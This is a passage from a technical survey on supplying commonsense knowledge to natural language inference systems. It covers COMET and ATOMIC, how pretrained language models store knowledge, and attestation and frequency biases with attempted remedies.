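COMET's training data included only one triple about mangoes, which described their use in salsa. COMET still completed (mango, IsA) with "fruit", while the same network trained only on triples, without GPT's pretraining, produced "spice". COMET therefore seems to have learned what a mango is from ordinary text, and what kind of answer IsA requires from the graph. Pretraining also improved results overall, with human raters accepting 91.7% of COMET's ConceptNet triples, compared with 83.5% for the network without it.

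### ATOMIC and its event relations

Bosselut and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on *ATOMIC*, a graph about events and the people involved in them. To build the graph, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 common events from stories, books and lists of idioms, and asked crowdworkers what would typically come before and after each. They used crowdworkers instead of extracting this knowledge from text because people rarely write it down. The graph has 877,000 triples and nine relations. PersonX is whoever performs the event, and the relations beginning with "o" concern other people.

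| Relation | What it expresses | Event | Example of an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X does it | X pays Y a compliment | to be nice |
| xNeed | what X has to do first | X makes Y's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | what X is like | X calls the police | lawful |
| xReact | how X feels afterwards | X pays Y a compliment | good |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | X pays Y a compliment | chat with Y |
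| xEffect | what happens to X | X calls the police | starts to panic |
| oReact | how others feel | X pays Y a compliment | flattered |
| oWant | what others want to do next | X calls the police | dispatch some officers |
| oEffect | what happens to others | X pays Y a compliment | smiles |

These relations suit pairs that depend on intuitive psychology, such as the one about the grinning woman who has supposedly been shot. If COMET completed "PersonX gets shot" with "hurt" under xReact, and "PersonX grins" with "happy", an entailment model could compare the two conflicting feelings. WordNet has no relation that links an event to a person's emotional reaction to it.

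### How good the output is

The raters judged whether each object plausibly completed its triple. They accepted 91.7% of COMET's first choices for ConceptNet and 77.5% for ATOMIC. Crowdworkers had accepted 86.2% of ATOMIC's own human-written triples, so COMET was about nine points below its ATOMIC training data. Acceptance varied widely between ATOMIC's relations, with raters accepting 92.2% of the objects for xReact but only 53.0% for xEffect.

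Precision falls when COMET generates more than one candidate. On ATOMIC it was 63.3% with two candidates and 56.5% with ten. Part of this drop is an artefact, because many events affect only X, so the right answer for the "other" relations is "none", which can appear only once among ten candidates. The ConceptNet figure somewhat overstates COMET's performance, because the test triples were the ones with the highest confidence scores in ConceptNet and about 41% of the triples COMET generated were already in the training set.

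The main limitation for NLI is that the raters saw each triple by itself. "A mango is a fruit" counts as correct whether the sentence pair is about fruit, prices or the colour of a shirt. So although COMET's precision is 91.7%, the share of pairs for which it supplies a useful fact could be far lower.

Nguyen and Razniewski (2021) used stricter criteria in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*. They trained COMET models on ConceptNet and on Ascent++, a graph extracted automatically from web pages, and published the output for about 10,900 subjects. The base models were GPT2-XL, a larger successor of GPT, and BART, a language model designed for generating text. Crowdworkers judged whether the statements were typically true and whether they were salient, meaning relevant to the subject. Nguyen and Razniewski measured recall by counting how many of 22,600 human-written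 sentences about everyday concepts had a close match in each collection.

| Collection | Typical (%) | Salient (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 93.6 | 80.0 | 1.7 |
| COMET (BART) trained on ConceptNet | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.7 |
| COMET (GPT2-XL) trained on ConceptNet | 66.6 | 63.8 | 7.3 |
| Ascent++ | 78.4 | 62.8 | 7.9 |
| COMET (BART) trained on Ascent++ | 69.8 | 50.6 | 1.9 |
| COMET (GPT2-XL) trained on Ascent++ | 57.2 | 37.2 | 4.9 |

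With ConceptNet, the GPT2-XL version of COMET more than quadrupled recall, but a third of its statements were not typical. For example, ConceptNet lists only "a meadow" as a location for rabbits, and the COMET models added the zoo, the cage and the pet store. With Ascent++, both COMET models were worse than the original graph on every measure. Nguyen and Razniewski suggest that a language model has little to add to a graph extracted from the web, since the model learned from much the same text. COMET is therefore most useful for extending a small, carefully made graph.

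Some of the errors would harm an entailment model. For the number of wheels on a bike, COMET ranked four first and two third. It also confused things that often occur together with things that belong together, for example by placing locomotives at bus stops. Of the 130 objects that one model generated for "chicken", 45 contained the word "chicken".

### Connecting COMET to an entailment model

Schuff and colleagues connected a ConceptNet-trained COMET to an entailment model based on ESIM and BERT. Their procedure has five steps:

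1. Split each sentence into noun and verb phrases. When they gave COMET a whole sentence, its output mostly related to the last few words.
2. Query COMET with every phrase and each of 15 relations, including IsA, HasA, AtLocation and UsedFor.
3. Turn each generated object, together with its relation, into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
4. For each relation, keep only the object whose vector is closest to that of the sentence it came from.
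5. Average the vectors of the surviving objects, which gives one vector for the premise and one for the hypothesis, and pass these to the classifier along with ESIM's own comparison of the sentences.

In the paper's example, "The dog is walking in the snow" is split into "The dog" and "is walking in the snow". For the HasA relation, COMET generates "bone" from the first phrase and "effect of freeze" from the second. "Effect of freeze" is closer to the whole sentence, so the system keeps it and drops "bone".

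The design could at several points lose the one fact a sentence pair needs, although Schuff and colleagues did not test these separately. Its 15 relations include SymbolOf but not Causes, and none expresses a motive or an emotional reaction, so the fact that being shot hurts has no obvious place. The design also keeps only one object per relation. In the paper's Frisbee example, the links from dog to animal and from Frisbee to plastic toy are both IsA facts about the same sentence, so only one can be kept unless a similar relation such as InstanceOf supplies the other.

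Step 4 also selects objects without considering the other sentence. If the hypothesis were about a bone, "bone" would be the object to keep, but the system would still drop it. Similarity to the source sentence is a questionable criterion because it favours objects that repeat what the sentence already contains, and COMET tends to repeat its input. A fact that links the premise to something new in the hypothesis may be rather dissimilar to the premise.

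Averaging then dilutes the remaining information. If all 15 relations yield an object, a single relevant fact makes up less than 7% of the vector. The classifier can't pick it out because it receives only the average. KIM, by contrast, passes on the relation for each pair of words. These losses may help explain why COMET did not improve label accuracy on e-SNLI, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that BERT already encoded the relevant facts.

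### COMET in abductive inference

Abductive NLI should suit COMET better, since the task is to explain how one event led to another, and ATOMIC consists of causes and effects. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, using the first and last sentences of five-sentence stories as the two observations. It also defined a harder version, abductive generation, in which the model must write the explanation itself.

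For this version, GPT-2 was trained to explain two observations, with and without inferences from COMET. COMET supplied one inference for each of nine ATOMIC relations per observation, or eighteen in total. One variant added these to the input as text. The other inserted eighteen vectors from COMET after the vectors of the input words, so that GPT-2 could attend to each inference without processing it as text. Crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation accounted for the observations.

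For a university course project, *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?*, Kim (2022) reran the three models with the published code. The project reports automatic scores such as BLEU and CIDEr, which measure overlap with human-written explanations, but no human ratings.

| Model | Accepted by raters (%) | BLEU | BLEU (Kim) | CIDEr | CIDEr (Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, observations only | 42.3 | 2.23 | 3.06 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
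| GPT-2 + COMET text | 38.3 | 2.29 | 3.13 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| GPT-2 + COMET vectors | 44.6 | 3.03 | 4.13 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| Human-written explanation | 96.0 | 8.25 | – | 53.6 | – |

Raters scored the explanations four points lower when COMET's inferences were added as text and about two points higher when they were added as vectors. Both variants use the same inferences, so the form in which GPT-2 received them evidently mattered. Even the vector variant scored more than 50 points below human-written explanations. In Kim's rerun, the vectors again gave a higher BLEU score but also the lowest CIDEr score, and Kim concludes that neither variant was very effective.

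In one of Kim's examples, Nikki wants candy and is later very angry with her mother. The human explanation is that her mother wouldn't buy any. GPT-2 alone wrote that Nikki got candy from her mother. The text variant wrote that she "got out of the deli", and the vector variant wrote that she went to the store for some candy. Knowing what a person who wants candy might do next doesn't help much here, because the model has to find an event that fits both observations and COMET processes each one separately.

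### Attention over COMET's inferences

Paul and Frank (2020), in *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Multi-Head Knowledge Attention*, found a better way to use COMET for abductive NLI. Their system first identifies who did what in each sentence, including the candidate explanation. It then uses COMET to generate inferences for each event under all nine ATOMIC relations, and replaces "PersonX" with the person's name. For example, from "Dotty ate something bad", it obtains "Dotty feels sick".

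RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, encodes the story, and a separate network encodes the inferences. Further layers then combine the two through attention:

softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q represents the words of the story, K and V both represent the inferences, and d is the dimension of the vectors. Each word receives a weighted mixture of the inferences, with more weight on those that match it. The system repeats this step over four layers. This model can learn which inferences to ignore, whereas Schuff and colleagues gave every surviving object the same weight.

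With the large version of RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.1%, compared with 91.4% for people. With the smaller version, it rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. When Paul and Frank instead gave the inferences to the large RoBERTa as extra text, accuracy reached only 84.9%. As in abductive generation, how much the knowledge helped depended heavily on the form in which the model received it.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the knowledge. L2R², from the same year, reached 86.8% by training a model to rank the explanations, so changing the training method could also produce a gain of about this size. Paul and Frank's system also adds layers, and they do not report a version trained from the start with meaningless inferences as input to those layers.

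To examine what COMET's inferences contribute, annotators looked at 100 questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly. They rated 20.5% of the inferences relevant, 47.3% partly relevant and the remaining third or so irrelevant. The new system answered 56 of these questions correctly, but guessing would get about 50 right because each question has only two options.

A test on the whole development set of 1,532 questions is more informative. Removing the relation types that annotators had found most relevant reduced accuracy from 87.9% to 85.4%, or about 38 fewer correct answers. Removing inferences at random led to about 15 fewer. The trained system evidently used some of COMET's inferences, and used the relevant ones more than the rest.

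### What later versions fixed

The first COMET could only learn the relations in its training graph. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built a larger graph with 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It keeps ATOMIC's nine social relations and adds others about objects and sequences of events. One of the largest additions is HinderedBy, which records what can prevent an event. For example, an allergy may prevent someone from adopting a cat. HinderedBy entries are useful for generalisations that have exceptions.

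The new graph leaves out synonyms, antonyms and IsA links, on the grounds that language models already encode them. An entailment model that used only the new COMET would therefore need another source for the word relations that helped KIM.

Raters accepted 84.5% of the output of a BART model trained on the new graph. They accepted 73.0% of the output of GPT-3, which had over 400 times as many parameters but had seen only a few examples in its prompt. Training on the graph raised GPT2-XL's acceptance rate from 36.6% to 72.5%. For the HinderedBy relation alone, raters accepted 85% of the BART model's output and 1.3% of the output of GPT2-XL without that training.

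None of the subjects in the test triples appeared as subjects in the training triples, so what the models knew about them must have come largely from pretraining. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest that COMET's training may mainly teach a model an "interface" for expressing what it already knows, rather than new knowledge. GPT-3's result fits this view, because a handful of examples brought it to the level that GPT2-XL reached only after training on the graph. The quality of the training triples still matters. Raters accepted only 42% of the triples in TransOMCS, an automatically extracted graph of 18 million, and models trained on it did slightly worse than GPT2-XL with no such training.

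If the knowledge is already in the language model, people may not need to write the triples. In 2021, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write them and then trained a COMET model on those triples, a method known as symbolic knowledge distillation. According to Nguyen and Razniewski, this COMET model outperformed GPT-3, which was a hundred times its size.

COMET was also weak on cultural knowledge. North American crowdworkers wrote ATOMIC, and COMET took "PersonX eats a dutch baby" literally, although a Dutch baby is a kind of pancake. *GD-COMET* (Bhatia and Shwartz, 2023) trained BART on 770,000 statements about food, clothing, rituals and other customs around the world before the usual COMET training. Students from five countries rated the output for cultural relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The Indian score rose from 2.32 to 2.62, and the South Korean score from 1.93 to 2.13.

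They also tested the model on multiple-choice questions about film scenes from four regions. A vision-and-language model scored 58.6% alone, 59.6% with COMET and 63.5% with GD-COMET. Compared with ordinary COMET, GD-COMET raised accuracy by seven points on African scenes and three points on Western scenes, so knowledge of non-Western customs may not explain the whole gain. The results are still evidence against the assumption that commonsense is roughly the same for everyone.

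The original COMET also sees only one event at a time. ParaCOMET, from 2021, generates inferences for a sentence in the context of a whole story. *Can Language Models Take A Hint?* (Yin, Lieberman and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to steer such models. In about half of the training examples, the input includes part of the desired triple, such as its subject. The user can later supply a similar hint to choose what the inference should be about. In NLI, COMET's output for the premise doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and a hint taken from the hypothesis might address this problem.

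### COMET in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use COMET, mostly as a ready-made component for tasks where its fixed list of relations is convenient. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes a dialogue system that uses the 2020 BART version of COMET to generate five types of inference, such as a speaker's intent, from the conversation and a description of the speaker's situation. The system combines these inferences to write a sympathetic reply.

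*MMCOMET* (2026) adds images to ATOMIC 2020, one of the graphs behind COMET, producing nearly a million entries for systems that reason about pictures and text. In the paper's experiments, this illustrated knowledge worked better than text alone or statements written by a large language model. The system also has a router that can leave out added knowledge when it predicts no benefit, which the entailment model of Schuff and colleagues could not do.

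In other work, large language models have replaced COMET. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o to write ATOMIC-style if-then triples about daily life in five countries, without training a COMET model. Local raters judged 81% to 97% of the English-language triples correct, depending on the country, but only 40% to 81% specific to the culture. For China, Egypt and Japan, English triples scored higher on both measures than triples in the local language.

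In NLI, Jayaweera and colleagues likewise prompt a language model for background knowledge. Their prompt contains both the premise and the hypothesis, so the model can write a statement that connects the two, which COMET cannot do when queried about a single phrase.

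## What does a pretrained language model supply, and when does its stored knowledge override the premise?

A pretrained language model can supply background knowledge without anyone stating it. If its training text linked gunshot wounds with pain often enough, the model may label the grin pair correctly without searching a graph or filtering COMET output. Since about 2019, most entailment models have used this kind of knowledge, including many that researchers built to test some other source.

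The same training also teaches a model many particular facts, and some of these appear as hypotheses. The model may then answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is true, even though the premise gives no reason to believe it.

### How pretraining stores knowledge

BERT is trained to fill in words hidden from a text, while GPT and most later models are trained to predict the next word. Knowledge of the world helps with both tasks. For example, a network completing "The pond froze overnight because it was so" does better if it gives "cold" a high probability, and when it doesn't, training adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over billions of words, the weights come to reflect grammar, word meanings and many facts, all mixed together. They have no separate entry for the fact that ponds freeze in the cold, so a user can't look it up or correct it the way they could with a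 ConceptNet triple.

In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested what such models had stored by turning facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences. Schuff and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models pick up commonsense knowledge during training. They also cite the 2019 paper *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models*, in which Tianda Li and colleagues found that pretraining helped with NLI and suggested combining it with resources compiled by people. Others then combined BERT with such resources, which usually improved results by a point or less.

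McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, distinguish the individual statements a model memorises, such as "Google owns YouTube", from the patterns of usage it learns across all its training text, such as how much more often people write "run" than "sprint". Much of the knowledge that NLI needs falls between the two. For example, a model has to generalise from many texts about particular people to learn that being shot hurts.

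### From stored knowledge to a label

One way to use this knowledge is to pass BERT's vector for each word to a separate classifier, as Schuff and colleagues' baseline does. They first fine-tuned BERT to predict SNLI labels from the premise and hypothesis, joined as one sequence. They then fed its word vectors into ESIM's encoder, whose output goes to a label classifier and to a component that writes an explanation. BERT's knowledge reaches the classifier only through these vectors. If its vector for "snow" has something in common with its vectors for "cold" and "winter", the classifier can learn from the labelled pairs what that overlap implies. The baseline labelled 89.2% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 84.2% for an earlier model with pre-BERT word vectors. Part of the gain may come from ESIM's word-by-word comparison of the two sentences, which the earlier model lacked.

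A language model can also write the label itself, as text. Schuff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on e-SNLI examples in two different orders. In GPT-LF ("label first"), each training text gives the premise, the hypothesis, the label and then the explanation. In GPT-EF ("explanation first"), the explanation comes before the label. Since the model predicts each word from everything before it, the order determines what the label can depend on:

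GPT-LF: P(label | pair) × P(explanation | pair, label)

GPT-EF: P(explanation | pair) × P(label | pair, explanation)

By the rules of probability the two products are equal, so an ideal model would do equally well in either order. In practice, GPT-EF generates a single explanation and bases its label on it. For the grin pair, it might first write that people who have been shot do not grin, and then use that sentence to choose "contradiction". If it wrote something false instead, the label would probably be wrong too. GPT-LF avoids this risk by choosing the label first, but its explanation cannot correct the label and may only be a justification after the fact. GPT-LF was slightly more accurate. Schuff and colleagues also found GPT-EF useful as a consistency check in an ensemble, where another model's vote counted only if GPT-EF reached the same label when given that model's explanation.

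Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user describes the task, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model outputs an answer. McKenna and colleagues measured the effect of these examples using AUC, which summarises performance over all confidence thresholds and is 50% for guessing. Without examples, LLaMA-65B scored 56.6% and PaLM-540B 61.5%. Four examples with short explanations raised these scores to 65.0% and 80.2%. The examples contain almost no knowledge relevant to the test pairs, so they must have helped the models use knowledge already stored during pretraining. Hwang and colleagues think COMET's training provides a similar "interface" to stored knowledge.

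A prompted model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt. McKenna and colleagues tried eight templates, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the three that reversed and negated the inference, such as "It is not the case that [hypothesis], let alone that [premise]". A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### How large models score on NLI

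Developers of large language models rarely publish NLI results. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) could find only one major release that included any, GPT-3 in 2020. They tested six base models, which were pretrained but not later trained to follow instructions. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B.

With no examples in the prompt, all six did poorly on every dataset except abductive NLI. One example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples. Even the best model stayed below 70% on the hardest part of ANLI. On abductive NLI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 85% and the 405-billion version was hardly better, so the dataset no longer separated strong models. RoBERTa had reached a similar score in 2020 after training on the task.

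Many of the remaining errors on MultiNLI (MNLI) may not be errors. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's wrong answers and found some room for interpretation in every pair. One pair depended on an unstated attitude towards Cuba, and 31 of its 100 annotators had chosen the same label as the model.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports more recent scores, from November 2026. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes RoBERTa, fine-tuned on NLI data, for comparison. The ANLI column averages all three rounds of that dataset, so it is not comparable with the 2024 figure for the hardest round.

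| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

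The best large models score barely higher than RoBERTa on MNLI but about 20 points higher on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, has the highest ANLI score and one of the lowest MNLI scores, though it was tested on only 400 items per dataset. The comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini, and its only OpenAI model dates from 2024, so these scores probably understate what the strongest systems can do.

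A model could also score well because it saw the test questions during pretraining. OLMo's training text is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a version of it for the premises. When they removed words from the pairs, accuracy fell about as much on pairs whose premise appeared in the training text as on the others, so memory of the benchmark did not seem to help the models with the altered pairs. The two researchers also assembled 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. On those without the usual giveaway wording, all eight language models scored between 93% and 98%. These pairs are easier than most because each was kept only if volunteers agreed with the intended label. Still, the models evidently had enough general knowledge to handle events that came after their training.

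The same paper shows how well models can do on stored knowledge alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, and deleted the evidence. The six models they tested kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised BioASQ, and a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. The models had most likely learned the biomedical facts from other texts. This may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a particular study supports a claim, because the model can give the same answer with or without the study.

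### Attestation bias

McKenna and colleagues measured how often this happens in NLI itself, using the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. They kept only the pairs where entailment holds in one direction. In one pair, the premise is that George Bush was the Governor of Texas, and the hypothesis is that George Bush is a politician from Texas. The correct label is entailment, because governors are politicians, but a model could also get this right by using stored knowledge about George Bush and ignoring the premise.

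McKenna and colleagues separate these two routes with the random premise task, which replaces the relation in the premise with a random one of a suitable type. The new premise is that George Bush resided in Texas, and the hypothesis stays the same. Living in a state does not imply being a politician, so the label is now "no entailment". A model that reasons from the premise should change its answer, while one that relies on recall will still predict "entailment".

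They also asked each model, in a separate prompt without any premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested, meaning that the training text probably supports it in some form. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when the hypothesis was attested, a tendency called attestation bias. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 41.3% for attested hypotheses and 18.8% for unattested ones, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

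A manual check showed that about 10% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. These cases inflate the error rates, but there is no obvious reason they would be more common among attested hypotheses. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias must arise in pretraining.

Stored knowledge can change scores drastically. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model answering from memory would get this right because the hypothesis is true. The same model would wrongly judge that "Google owns YouTube" entails "Google bought YouTube", because that hypothesis is also true, though it does not follow from ownership. McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether attestation agreed with the label. The table gives AUC, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

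| Model | Levy/Holt, memory agrees | Levy/Holt, memory disagrees | RTE-1, memory agrees | RTE-1, memory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, two of the three models were close to guessing when their stored knowledge favored the wrong answer, as it did for nearly half of the pairs. The drop was smaller on RTE-1, the first RTE test set, where PaLM's performance hardly fell. Levy/Holt is therefore close to a worst case, perhaps because it gives a model only a bare relation between two names, while RTE-1 sentences are longer and more varied.

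Names seem to trigger recall of stored knowledge. McKenna and colleagues took pairs such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" and replaced the names with others of the same type, which leaves the label unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y", 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with common ones. Common names did more harm than rare ones, perhaps because a model has many stored statements about Helsinki, none of which mentions exporting Granny Smith apples, and so has more evidence against the hypothesis.

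SNLI and most everyday text describe unnamed people, so a model has no stored facts about them to recall. Attestation bias therefore probably matters less in such text than in news, history, law and company records.

### Frequency bias

When names don't help, models seem to rely on a cruder signal, which is how common the wording is in the premise and the hypothesis. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the reverse doesn't hold. "Consists chiefly of" is also much rarer than "contains", so a model that predicted entailment whenever the premise used rarer wording than the hypothesis would get both directions right without using the meaning of either sentence.

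To test for this, McKenna and colleagues reused the random premises, where "entailment" is nearly always wrong, and replaced the names with placeholders to block recall. They estimated how common each phrase was from Google's counts of phrases in books, and excluded the third of pairs in which premise and hypothesis were about equally common. When the premise was rarer than the hypothesis, wrong "entailment" answers were 1.6 times as likely for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM. They call this tendency the relative frequency bias.

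The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared verbs in WordNet with the broader verbs above them, such as "whisper" with "talk", and found the broader ones about three times as frequent on average. Since a specific statement usually entails a more general one, frequency is a fair guide to the direction of entailment, except when a common expression entails a rarer one.

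The rule is much more useful on some datasets than on others. In Levy/Holt's entailment pairs, the hypothesis verbs are on average more than twice as frequent as the premise verbs. In MNLI and RTE, the difference is 5% or less. Training on MNLI therefore encourages the rule much less than training on pairs like Levy/Holt's.

### Remedies and their side effects

McKenna and colleagues tried to correct this by telling GPT-3.5 to disregard whether the statements were true. Wrong "entailment" answers fell only slightly, from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the rest. They were still 2.2 times as common for attested hypotheses.

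Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to remove the bias through training. They extracted general rules from news text, such as that a person assassinated in a place died there. They filled in names at random, producing pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". The inference is sound but both sentences are false, so recall doesn't help. They fine-tuned four models on 11,000 such pairs, half of them entailments, and repeated the random premise task. For comparison, they prompted the original models with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the attestation bias, defined here as the difference in percentage points between the rates of "entailment" answers for attested and unattested hypotheses.

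| Model | Unchanged | Step-by-step prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The DeepSeek model learned from the output of a reasoning model, and it started with more bias than the plain Llama of the same size. Step-by-step prompting reduced the bias everywhere but also lowered AUC on the ordinary Levy/Holt pairs, for instance from 66.9% to 62.4% with Llama 3 8B. Training raised the 8B model's AUC on those pairs to 73.7%. For Llama 3 70B, training made no difference on the ordinary pairs but added seven points when common names replaced the original ones.

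Whether this is a clean success depends on what the models learned from those 11,000 pairs. In their study of frequency, Cheng, Wang and Steedman split Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the frequency pattern and pairs that break it, and compared AUC before and after the same training.

| Model | Pairs that follow the pattern | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
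| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Almost all of the improvement is on pairs where the frequency rule gives the right answer. This is because the hypothesis verbs are nearly six times as frequent as the premise verbs in the half of the training pairs that are entailments, while in the other half the premise verbs are more frequent. The models had lost one shortcut, but this imbalance strongly encouraged them to use another. Balancing the training pairs by frequency would show how much of the improvement remains.

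*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the bias instead of removing it. A language model rewrites the premise into several true versions, keeping the relation but changing the names. The system then asks the entailment question for each version and combines the answers. To test whether "Apple owns Samsung" entails "Apple bought Samsung", it could ask about Google and YouTube, and about Google and Gmail. A model relying on recall would answer yes for YouTube, which Google bought, and no for Gmail, which Google built itself. If owning something entailed having bought it, the hypothesis would be true whenever the premise was, so the mixed result counts against entailment. The method improved the results of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but it made frequency bias stronger.

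Models also make the opposite error, rejecting a conclusion that follows from the premises because it is factually false. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on logic problems from six datasets. Some of the premises contradicted the facts, stating for example that all cats are Siamese. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with the models' stored knowledge and 58% when it did not, although they were instructed to reason only from the premises. The gap hardly depended on the length of the argument but grew sharply when the argument involved negation.

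Joishy and colleagues halved the gap, to seven points, by having the model label the conclusion as believable or not before judging the argument. This may have helped where telling GPT-3.5 to ignore the truth of a statement failed, because an explicit note that the statement is false becomes part of the text from which the model reasons, while the instruction leaves the conflict unstated. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference may have other causes.

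Published random-premise results seem to stop with models from early 2025, and it is unclear how strong attestation bias is in the leading models of late 2026. Interest in the general problem has continued. *SemEval*, an annual series of language-processing competitions, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to it. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, entrants had to judge whether 960 syllogisms were valid, with believable and unbelievable conclusions in balanced numbers. The score penalises systems whose judgments depend on believability:

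score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

CE, the content effect, measures that dependence on believability. A system with an accuracy of 90 and no content effect scores 90. A content effect of 1 reduces the score to 90 / (1 + ln 2), or about 53, so under this formula even a slight dependence lowers the score more than many ordinary mistakes would.

### Background knowledge without a verdict on the hypothesis

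McKenna and colleagues write that NLI predictions should rest "solely on general language understanding, not prior knowledge". This rule suits their test, from which they deliberately excluded datasets about world knowledge. The grin pair shows that it is too strict for NLI in general.

A better rule is that knowledge may connect the premise to the hypothesis but may not replace the premise. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions from a company's HR rulebook. If an employee asks whether unused holiday carries over to the next year, the system needs to know that "annual leave" means holiday, which connects the rulebook's wording to the question. It may also have stored the fact that many companies let staff carry over five days. If the rulebook doesn't cover this, using that fact is harmful, because the answer will sound right but have no basis in the document.

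The two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart from a model's output. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for any reader who knows where Paris is. A model can predict entailment here because Paris is in France, or because it has stored the fact that there are Algerians in France. Changing the premise to "There are Algerians in Madrid" separates the two explanations, since only a model relying on the stored fact would still predict entailment. Replacing Paris and France with "location X" and "location Y" would stop the model from relying on that fact, but would also stop it from using the geography.

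The labels may have the same problem. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts. The standard in NLI is what a typical human reader would infer, so some annotators have presumably marked true hypotheses as entailed a little too readily, and a model with the same bias would be scored as correct on those examples.

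Reasoning at length before answering may help a model keep the premise apart from its stored knowledge, but it may also push the model too far towards formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 200 short arguments, some of which are valid in textbook logic but unacceptable in ordinary conversation. One argument infers "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" from "2 + 2 does not equal 5". Classical logic allows this because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. The reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. Non-reasoning models built on the same base, when prompted to think step by step, were often closer to everyday judgment. Asking for an answer based on plausibility, relevance and common sense moved every model towards everyday judgment, but two of the four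 reasoning models still showed no clear preference for the everyday reading.

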